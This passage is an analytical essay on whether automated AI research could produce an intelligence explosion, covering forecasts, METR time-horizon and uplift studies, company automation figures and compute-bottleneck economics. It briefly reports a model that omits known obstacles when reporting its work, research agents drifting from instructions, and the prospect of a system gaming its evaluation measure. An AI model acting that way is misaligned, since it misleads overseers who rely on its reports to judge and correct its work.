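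By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at roughly 70% to 90%, and Kokotajlo used 75% for his own forecast. But the group had dropped its benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one it missed on SWE-bench Verified, and its compute predictions for late 2025, so these figures don't necessarily mean that events were catching up with the scenario. The group's largest error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in public opinion. The survey it had chosen showed no increase, but AI seemed much more prominent to the group, which wondered whether it should have chosen a different measure.

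Kokotajlo uses the pace to adjust his dates, so if events are roughly following the scenario but more slowly, he expects the rest of it to happen later. This is reasonable for estimating a date, but it treats every shortfall as a delay. A pace of 65% postpones the explosion and a pace of 30% would postpone it further, but neither would show that the loop doesn't work. The predictions for 2025 also cover a period before AI takes over the research, so their accuracy is only weak evidence about what happens afterwards.

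Whether the results count against the argument depends on what its critics would have predicted. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that people can expect human-level AI to take a long time without expecting slow progress on benchmarks, because they may think benchmarks are a poor guide to how close it is. Epoch sees this as a crucial difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize. If both sides expect similar scores, the scores can't settle their disagreement.

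Other critics did expect slower progress, and their forecasts were generally inaccurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts by several groups with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, though by less, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. A pace of 65% therefore counts against *AI 2027*, but it may count even more heavily against people who predicted slower progress.

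The result could be different for measures closer to real research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's data on its own work. In that data, the length of task that AI could handle at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than the scenario predicts. Naam thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks because a computer has to be able to mark the answers.

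### Data that developers control

Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic because the company hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. Even when a premise is stated in a testable form, outsiders may lack the data to test it.

METR had much better access in its November 2026 study of Anthropic, but Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could help competitors speed up their research.

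The choice of models in a test can change the result. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had earlier estimated that its models were improving 1.7 times as fast as before, and that METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models. The blogger Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says that someone looking only at public models could still argue for a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. A test statement about the speed of progress should therefore specify whether unreleased models count, and what happens if the developer won't share their scores.

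Access also depends on the developer's goodwill, since company policy determines what groups like METR can see (Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026). Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's May review, though it let METR publish without redactions. An independent trust had the authority to request an outside review of Anthropic's next risk report, in August, but Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that it had not done so.

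### Choosing questions with conditional trees

Good tests take time and money, so it helps to know which answers would change people's minds the most. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) developed a method for finding out. They worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to apply it to the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

They interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Each person estimated the probability of extinction and then named events that would significantly change that estimate. Each event had to be at least 10% likely, in some cases assuming that an earlier event had happened. A conditional tree is a diagram of such events that shows how much more or less likely each one makes the next.

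The researchers turned the events into 75 questions with precise conditions. For example, they turned a fear that AI systems would take over people's rights into a question about 2030 with several thresholds, including AI preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how their probability of extinction would change if it did or didn't happen.

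The researchers used these answers to calculate each question's value of information, which is how much learning the answer should change a person's forecast on average. A question about a dramatic event can score poorly on this measure. Suppose someone gives an outcome a probability of 0.20. An event with a 1% chance of happening would raise this to 0.60, and another with a 40% chance would raise it to 0.30. Learning whether the unlikely event happens changes the forecast by less than 1 percentage point on average, because the answer is almost always no. The average change for the other event is 8 points.

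The most informative question in the study was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and the response would be ineffective. On average, knowing the answer would resolve about 6.3% of the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction. A question about revenue from deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, ranked third at 1.7%. For comparison, the best of ten popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms scored only 0.28%. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms.

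These rankings concern extinction, so they don't show which questions would be most informative about an intelligence explosion. The method would work for the five premises, though it might produce a different list of questions for each side. The superforecasters, who were relatively sceptical, learned most from questions about concrete harm. The experts, most of whom were very worried, put more weight on questions about advanced capabilities and on whether developers had succeeded in making AI safe. McCaslin and colleagues call this difference weak evidence because the groups were small.

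The forecasters also had at most a minute for each question, and their answers record how much they expect to change their minds, which may differ from how they react when the event happens. The researchers propose checking this once the questions start to resolve in 2030. Ten of the questions are open to the public in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a forecasting series that runs until 2100.

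## First premise: AI systems can do the work of AI research

The automation premise holds that AI systems will be able to do nearly all the work of AI research at at least one leading developer by the end of 2029, in time for the target claim. "Nearly all" means about nine-tenths of the hours people would need to do the work without AI, which is roughly the share that a ninefold speed-up requires.

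Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Automating AI Research* that AI will take over AI research from end to end. He says he holds this view reluctantly because its implications are so large.

### Why nine tasks in ten are not enough

AI research includes writing code, running experiments, deciding which ideas deserve compute, and judging whether a finding is real and whether to continue. Running experiments means getting programs to work on many chips at once and finding out why they crash.

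Suppose a project has ten tasks that take 100 days in all, and AI takes over nine of them. The tenth, choosing the question and revising it as results come in, might take 40 days. AI would then have automated 90% of the tasks but only 60% of the work.

Counting hours instead of tasks corrects this error but does not account for how the tasks depend on each other. A badly chosen question wastes all the code and compute that go into answering it. Automating one task can also create more work elsewhere, since ten times as many experiments produce ten times as many results for people to judge. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

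Errors also accumulate when nobody corrects them. A system that gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time will get all ten right only 35% of the time, if the errors are independent and it can't fix them. A person who steps in once or twice can rescue a project that would otherwise fail, so work that AI did with occasional help is a poor guide to what it could do alone.

### Code, experiments and time horizons

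The evidence for the premise is strongest for writing code. According to The Decoder, by mid-2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's leadership has estimated a share of more than 90%, but that estimate includes scripts and experimental code.

These shares measure who wrote the lines, not who did the research. An engineer who specifies a change precisely and then checks it may have done most of the thinking. Anthropic's engineers were also shipping eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was that Claude Mythos Preview quadrupled their output, though Anthropic thinks the true figure is somewhat lower.

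Anthropic also tests how much a model can speed up a piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. An experienced researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The test gives the model an exact score to improve, but much of research has no such score.

METR's time horizons cover a wider range of tasks, mostly in software. METR times skilled people on each task, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model's chance of success is 50%. Task length is measured in human working time, so a model with a 12-hour horizon may finish a 12-hour task in minutes.

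Claude Opus 3, released in March 2024, had a horizon of about four minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in early 2026. Anthropic says the horizon used to double every seven months and now doubles roughly every four. METR estimated that Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least" 16 hours and said this was near the top of what it could measure without new tasks.

METR considers time horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. The time horizon is the task length at which a model fails half the time, and METR can estimate it well only if the model fails enough tasks. A very capable model fails few tasks, so one or two results can move the estimate by hours. Uncertainty was already large for Claude Opus 4.5, a weaker model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes,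 with an upper limit of more than 20 hours that METR attributed to limited data.

The measured horizon also depends heavily on the required success rate. At 80% instead of 50%, the same measurements gave Opus 4.5 a horizon of only 27 minutes. (METR has since remeasured the model.) Whether a 50% success rate is good enough depends on how easily someone can recognise a success. If a quick test identifies correct answers, a developer can run five independent attempts and have a 97% chance that at least one works. If a person has to spend a day studying each attempt, every failure uses up a day of their time.

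### Whether AI research can be checked like mathematics

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research is mostly the kind of work where success is easy to recognise. In the essay that Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes, he points out that models in 2023 couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, and Patel says it took 88 hours. He argues that AI research resembles this kind of mathematics, because a persistent system can find many improvements that people haven't had time to look for.

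Cindy Wu objected on X that someone must first define the measure an AI system is supposed to improve. She argues that most of the work of building general AI is turning vague goals into measures that a system can't game. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers that good measures already exist. During pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, developers check how well it predicts text they kept out of the training data, which Patel calls extremely verifiable. He also suggests measuring how fast a system masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, and whether it could work out general relativity from texts written before 1700.

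The prediction measure is his best example, since developers already rely on it. But using it is much slower than checking a proof, because each test of a new idea requires a training run, and an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. A system that chooses its own training data could also improve its score by picking text that resembles the test, without becoming more capable in general. Wu's objection therefore still partly applies, even to a measure this exact.

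Patel also responds to Wu's claim that the hard work is in the data. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better designs did. The data had improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers can do this without expertise in other fields, so Patel expects that AI can do it too. The comparison doesn't cover the private tasks and environments that companies use in later training, which are closer to what Wu had in mind.

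Another critic, who uses AI at work every day, told Patel he saw nothing like this happening. Patel agrees that today's systems are worse than people at almost everything, and he has argued for a year and a half that their weakness at learning limits their usefulness. But he thinks a system could be excellent at AI research and still be bad at most jobs.

Naam accepts part of this. He expects superhuman AI in fields where machines can generate unlimited practice problems and check the answers, including formal mathematics and parts of programming. He doubts that superhuman ability in mathematics brings superhuman judgement. The two men therefore disagree more about how much of AI research consists of checkable tasks than about what AI can learn from them.

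Anthropic compared its models' judgement with people's at 129 moments in real research sessions when the person had taken a poor detour. Mythos Preview suggested a better next step than the person's 64% of the time, up from 51% for Opus 4.5. But Anthropic chose only moments when people had gone wrong, so the comparison doesn't show how often the models would have gone wrong where people chose well. Anthropic says it is unclear whether current training methods can produce "research taste", the ability to pick good problems and spot dead ends early.

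### Two unpublished research questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of judgement directly. The study gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

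Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had a $3,000 budget for model use, paid GPU time for experiments, full control of a computer and access to the web. It could also send drafts to several AI reviewers. The team gave each agent five days, then extended the limit to six.

The authors rejected both papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on tabular data 1 out of 6. But the engineering had gone well. The agents repaired crashed GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and needed human help with only one technical fault. Nine of the 11 colleagues who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

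The agents' opening ideas were also reasonable, and both authors noticed that these ideas resembled their own early approaches. The agents did worse once those ideas ran into difficulty. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent used small tests to reject six approaches within 14 hours, then argued that no detector of the intended kind could work. The reviewer called this argument a "proof by example" fallacy. Neither agent started again, though both had plenty of time and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

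Kirgis and colleagues identify five recurring failures:

- The agents misjudged what counts as publishable research.
- They responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of redesigning the study.
- They didn't abandon approaches that had failed.
- They managed their time and money badly.
- They gradually stopped following instructions, and both papers exceeded the page limit.

The team repeated the experiment on tabular data with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software and saw much the same problems. The agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

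Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and might have preferred their own answers, which they had spent months on. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Conference reviews are also unreliable. When NeurIPS ran its review process twice on the same papers, it found that a second committee would have rejected about half of those accepted. But scores of 1 and 2 out of 6 are not borderline, and the team released the reviews so that others could check them.

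The lack of a human comparison is a more serious gap. The original authors had months, and nobody gave a skilled researcher the same question, budget and six days. The agents also had to submit a paper, whereas a person might have reported that the question needed more time. Anthropic had deliberately limited Claude Fable 5's ability to do frontier AI research, so the team couldn't test the company's strongest model.

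It is also uncertain how much open-ended research an AI company needs. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier development depends on it and how much on improving results on known measures. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart and that most progress in between is incremental. If so, AI could do nearly all the work, measured in hours, while still failing at open-ended questions. People would still have to supply the rare breakthroughs, but this division of work might be enough over a twelve-month period.

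Over 15 rounds of revision, the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later. This result could eventually help Patel's side, because a reviewer that could reliably recognise good research would give developers something to train against, as a proof checker does in mathematics. But both papers were bad, so the experiment doesn't show whether the reviewer can recognise good research or would reject any paper.

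### What the companies report

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation, though some of that time may produce nothing useful. The agents' output had grown since January in every category of work, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the total. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue, so the intern claim mainly concerns writing code and running experiments.

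Anthropic publishes an R&D Automation Index, which rates how large a part Claude plays in the company's AI research. In its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of this work under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Naam puts the total above 90% if work where Claude collaborates is included, but he notes that Anthropic's graph shows no work that Claude completes autonomously.

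Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. If they exaggerate Claude's contribution, the 26% is too high, though the rise since February could still be real if they exaggerated equally throughout. METR's study of Anthropic gives some outside support for the broad picture. The Indian Express reports that people remained in control and used AI largely as a research assistant, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

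In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was its first publicly released model to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, according to the safety report quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In the April 2025 version of its rules, OpenAI set that threshold at the equivalent of giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, so a model could qualify without choosing questions or judging results. OpenAI also found that the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, which would make automated research harder to trust.

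### Fifteen minutes or sixteen hours

OpenAI's September post also contains the figures that sceptics cite most. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks its researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. Naam calculates from OpenAI's chart that agents succeeded without human intervention on only 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. He puts the 80% time horizon at roughly 15 minutes. METR estimated an 80% horizon of three hours for Mythos Preview, and *AI 2027* had forecast about 11 hours for July 2026, 44 times Naam's figure.

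Naam concedes that the measures he uses aren't directly comparable. They differ in the tasks they cover, who judges the work and how much human help they allow.

| Measure | What it counts | Who judges | Human help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon | Self-contained tasks | Mostly automatic scoring | None | At least 16 hours at 50% success |
| OpenAI research tasks | Researchers' own requests | AI classifier | Counts against the agent | About 15 minutes at 80% success |
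| R&D Automation Index | Anthropic's AI research | Anthropic's models | Supervision | Claude leads 26% |
| Merged code | Code in production | A count | Any amount | Over 80% |
| Unpublished questions | Complete research papers | Original authors | Very little | Both papers rejected |

Naam's figure uses an especially strict standard for human help. A researcher may step in to save time when the agent would have succeeded alone. Real requests also leave out background that a colleague would know, while benchmark designers try to write everything down. OpenAI says that over half of the successes on tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. This is consistent with the research-intern claim, which allows for human direction.

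These differences in method probably explain some of the gap, but they don't explain the trend as easily. Naam finds that July's results were about the same as the average for January to July. If the horizon on real tasks had been doubling every four months, July's would have been about 1.7 times as long as the horizon in the middle of that period. Researchers may have been giving the agents harder tasks as the year went on, which would hide some improvement. OpenAI reports that success rates generally rose for tasks of several lengths, but those rates may include tasks that agents finished with help.

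The trend matters more for the premise than the current level does, because the deadline was 41 months away in July. If a 15-minute horizon doubled every four months, it would reach about 300 hours, or seven and a half working weeks, by the end of 2029, which would make the premise quite plausible. If it doubled every seven months, it would reach only about 14 hours, and people would still direct nearly every project. Seven months of data from one company, all from before it released GPT-6 Astra, aren't enough to show which rate is more likely.

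### A test statement for the automation premise

The following test statement, this reference's own proposal, sets a higher bar than the earlier example about entry-level researchers:

"By the end of 2029, expert reviewers who don't know who did the work will accept an AI system's papers on 100 unpublished AI research questions at least 90% as often as papers by experienced researchers. If they accept the AI system's papers less than half as often, that will count against the premise."

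An outside evaluator would take half the questions from leading developers' internal projects, so that the test covers the research those companies need. For the other half, the evaluator would supply only a broad topic, and the AI system and the researchers would choose their own questions. Both would have one month and the same compute for experiments. The researchers would be new to the questions, which would provide the human comparison that the NeurIPS experiment lacked.

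The evaluator would also count every paper, so a developer couldn't submit many and report only the best. An editor would put all the papers into a common style before review, since reviewers might otherwise recognise an AI system by its prose.

If reviewers accepted half of the human papers, chance would typically move the difference between the two acceptance rates by about 7 percentage points. The test could therefore distinguish a system that matches researchers from one that does half as well, but it couldn't reliably distinguish 90% of the human rate from 100%. Running the same test at the end of 2027 would let both sides check their forecasts while they could still revise them.

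## Second premise: automated research makes AI progress much faster

The speed-up premise is that once AI does nearly all the research at a leading developer, overall AI progress becomes several times faster, despite limits on compute, experiments and data. It could be false even if automation succeeds, because a company that replaced all its researchers with AI systems could still have too few chips for those systems to speed up progress that much.

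This premise covers only the pace of AI progress soon after research is automated. That pace has to be about five times the pace before automation, unless it rises during the year. The returns premise covers whether it rises.

### Uplift and acceleration

Uplift compares what people get done with AI to what they would get done without it, while acceleration compares a developer's current progress to its past progress.

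Suppose an engineer spends half her time on code and writes it eight times as fast with AI. If she keeps the same mix of tasks, a job that used to take 16 hours now takes nine, one for the code and eight for everything else, so she is only about 1.8 times as fast overall. Her company gains less than that if its research also needs compute and its supply of compute hasn't grown. Its progress might not accelerate at all, because the help from AI could be just enough to offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

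Progress can also accelerate without any uplift, for instance because a company buys chips faster or discovers a new kind of model. A total can accelerate even when none of its parts does. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annualised 8 times in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic ten times, so the combined rate rose largely because Anthropic's share of the total grew.

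The premise is about acceleration caused by AI, but most of the available data are about uplift. Estimating acceleration from uplift requires some account of what else research needs.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. The same reasoning applies to any process with a part that nobody can speed up. If a share p of the original time becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, then:

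Total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and researchers spend 20 of them waiting for training runs. If AI makes the other 80 days' work ten times as fast, the project takes 28 days, a 3.6-fold speed-up. If AI makes that work 100 times as fast, the project takes 20.8 days, a 4.8-fold speed-up. Even if the work took no time, the 20 days of waiting would remain. If 20% of a process can't be sped up, the whole process can therefore become at most five times as fast.

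If AI makes part of the research process ten times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process can become five times as fast only if the unchanged part originally took no more than about 11% of the time.

But the 20 days may not be fixed. Automated researchers could test ideas on smaller models, stop bad runs early, or work on another project while they wait. These remedies have limits, since running more projects on the same chips means a longer wait for each. The size of the speed-up therefore depends on how well extra thinking can make up for a shortage of compute.

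### The elasticity of substitution

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). It is the percentage by which a cost-minimising company changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. The inputs here are research labour, from people or AI, and compute for experiments.

If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and if it is below 1, they are complements. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, gives butter and margarine as an example of substitutes and left and right shoes as an example of complements. The usual formula for combining two inputs is:

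F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is total research effort, K is compute, L is labour, and γ is the weight on compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), which economists call Cobb-Douglas. The table shows how much research effort grows if compute stays fixed and the two inputs have equal weight.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
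|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

The row for σ = 0.5 matches Amdahl's law for a process in which half the time is fixed. Whenever σ is below 1, fixed compute limits research effort, however much labour is added.

People who argue about compute bottlenecks therefore often ask whether σ is above or below 1. That matters most for growth that continues indefinitely, but the target claim requires only one very fast year. Such a year is possible with a σ of 0.8 if AI supplies enough labour, but not with a σ of 0.5 unless compute has a much smaller weight than labour.

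### Opposite answers from the same data

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ for AI research using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The data contain 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If compute and labour are substitutes, compute per employee should have risen by a larger proportion than the relative price of compute fell. It did, and the paper estimates σ at 2.58.

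Their second version counts experiments instead of raw compute. Realistic tests of new ideas may have to grow along with the best models, and the input that matters would then be the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Compute became cheaper, but the price of each of these experiments rose faster than wages. This version gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding automated researchers achieves nothing unless the number of large experiments also rises.

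Both results rest on weak data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for each company's research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This makes the number of large experiments constant by assumption, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Their headcounts include staff who don't do research, and some of their wages come from job advertisements.

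The first estimate also depends on the choice of data and method. With only data from 2020 onward, it falls to 1.49 with a wide margin of error. When Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently, it falls to 0.89. They describe their results as qualitatively similar throughout, but in the model, whether the estimate is above or below 1 determines whether compute sets a ceiling.

The two versions differ over whether small experiments are good enough. Eth and Davidson had suggested that better algorithms would reduce the compute that experiments need. In Whitfill and Wu's second version this doesn't help, because the same algorithms make the largest models more powerful in the same proportion, and experiments have to scale up with them. Better extrapolation from small experiments would help. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably showed how an idea would work at full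 size, the same chips could support a thousand times as many useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu assume that the ability to extrapolate stays constant. If automated researchers were better at it than people, a shortage of compute would slow them less.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research takes a position between the two estimates. According to Kwa, he argues that the speed of AI research could be roughly labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, which means a σ of 1. With compute fixed, a fivefold speed-up would then require 19 times as much labour, and a ninefold speed-up would require 54 times as much.

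These numbers are harder to reach than they may look, even for a company that could make thousands of copies of its automated researchers. Labour in Greenblatt's formula means everyone working faster, and 19 copies of a researcher get less done than one researcher who works 19 times as fast. Copies may duplicate each other's work, and some steps can't start until others have finished.

### Trials and surveys of developers

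METR has tried to measure uplift in randomised trials. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task (METR, 2026). In the first trial, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). According to Kwa, the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

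A second trial began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

METR considers the second set of results unreliable and probably too low. More developers refused to do half of their work without AI, and METR was paying them $50 an hour, down from $150. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most. Some developers also worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

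Time per task is also a weak measure of uplift because people with AI take on work they would otherwise have skipped, and finishing a barely useful program ten times as fast adds little. METR (2026) therefore asked separately in its survey about speed and about the value of people's work. METR's *Featured Research* puts the median change in value reported by 349 technical workers at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR gives reasons to doubt that the gains are so large. One obvious reason is that people misjudged their own speed in the first trial.

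Claims from inside AI companies are higher. Anthropic's staff had estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them 4 times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, this means Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having employees who worked four times as fast without it, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood considered an uplift that large very unlikely. *My picture of the present in AI*, published shortly before the Mythos announcement, estimated that AI had sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by a factor of about 1.6.

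### Eight times as much code

It is harder for people to misremember how much they produced than how fast they worked. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in daily code per engineer, and Kwa worked out what that rise implies for a researcher's total output.

He assumes that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and that AI helps with nothing else. If σ between code and other work is 1, the uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83. The uplift stays between 2.75 and 2.91 for any σ from 0.5 to 2. If σ is 0.5, code and other work are complements and researchers have limited use for extra code, so they would write eight times as much only if AI had made coding 23 times as fast. That would also free a lot of time for their other work. If σ is 2, the two are substitutes and researchers would move most of their time into coding, so coding would only need to be 4.8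 times as fast to explain the same output.

When σ is zero, no gain in coding speed fits the data, because researchers could use at most twice as much code if half the job were a strict bottleneck. So if the new code is about as useful as the old, the strict form of Amdahl's law doesn't describe how Anthropic's researchers use code.

Anthropic's eightfold increase in lines of code may overstate the uplift from AI. In METR's first trial, work done with AI contained between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines as work done without it. Adjusting for the middle value of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's increase to 4.4. Assuming also that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code gives an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1. Researchers may also write code that contributes little, or write it because it has become fun. Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, and he notes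 that colleagues at METR disagree with him.

In Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 2.5 makes the company's research about 1.7 times as fast if compute is unchanged.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR measured Anthropic's progress and asked how much of it was due to AI. According to the access list that Zvi quotes, METR had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents and about 15 staff interviews. The Indian Express reports that the unreleased models included three that had finished training between July and October.

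The main measurement uses Anthropic's own index, the AECI. Since October 2025, the company's scores on it have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had therefore made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its old pace. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

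METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. According to Infobae, METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI but stresses how uncertain this number is. AI would then account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in the index result, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

This matches the figure from Kwa's estimate and Greenblatt's formula, but confirms it only weakly, because the exponents in the formula are rough, both estimates concern the same company, and Kwa works at METR. The employees' own estimates fit less well. In informal polls in October, they put their uplift from the newest model at up to 12 times. Under the formula, a 12-fold uplift across the company would make progress almost four times as fast, about twice what METR found. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because employees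 had put little effort into their answers and individual gains don't add up to an equal gain for the company.

The 80% is harder to check than the 1.9. METR couldn't observe Anthropic doing the same research without AI, so it had to judge what would have happened, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR used. METR also thinks other causes played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025. Its published finding on compute covers training, but more compute for experiments or for running AI agents might also have contributed.

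METR lists possible errors in both directions, and uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints the list in German. METR may have underestimated the acceleration if some growth rates have recently risen further, or because the AECI has sometimes understated gains in real use. It may have overestimated the acceleration if Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. For example, if a company gains 10 points a year in a slow period but normally gains 13, a rise to 19 is 1.9 times the slow rate but only about 1.5 times the normal one.

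The AECI also concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check, which can be misleading. In one case summarized in METR's *Notes*, recent AI agents wrote fixes that passed a coding benchmark's automated tests, but the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of them. A constant gap of this kind would make models look better than they are without exaggerating how fast they improve, so the 1.9 would be too high only if the gap were widening.

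Despite these weaknesses, the result is significant because it was unexpected. METR's staff had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, given diminishing returns and the field's dependence on more compute. Zvi reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. People who considered compute a severe constraint have more reason to change their minds than people who already expected a doubling.

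### Bottlenecks that appear later

METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It added that its understanding of these bottlenecks had changed several times during the study and that it wasn't confident in its assessment.

A company can also double its pace before a bottleneck becomes severe. In the 100-day project, researchers at first spend 20% of their time waiting for training runs. When the project goes twice as fast, the same 20 days of waiting take up 40% of its 50 days. When it goes 3.6 times as fast, waiting takes up 71%. The speed-up premise concerns a company that has sped up much more than Anthropic had by October 2026, so the lack of a visible bottleneck at Anthropic is only modest evidence for the premise.

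The current acceleration also comes mainly from AI that assists people. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. Automating the remaining human work should therefore raise the figure above 1.7, though it would have to rise a great deal to reach 5.

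### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Anthropic watches for AI to cause a sustained doubling of the company's overall pace of progress. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Kwa quotes, the company said it was "well short of" that point. In its August risk report, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), it said that AI had made its research significantly faster but that it didn't yet believe the work was going twice as fast. METR reviewed both the public report and a private version and, according to KSL, concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration".

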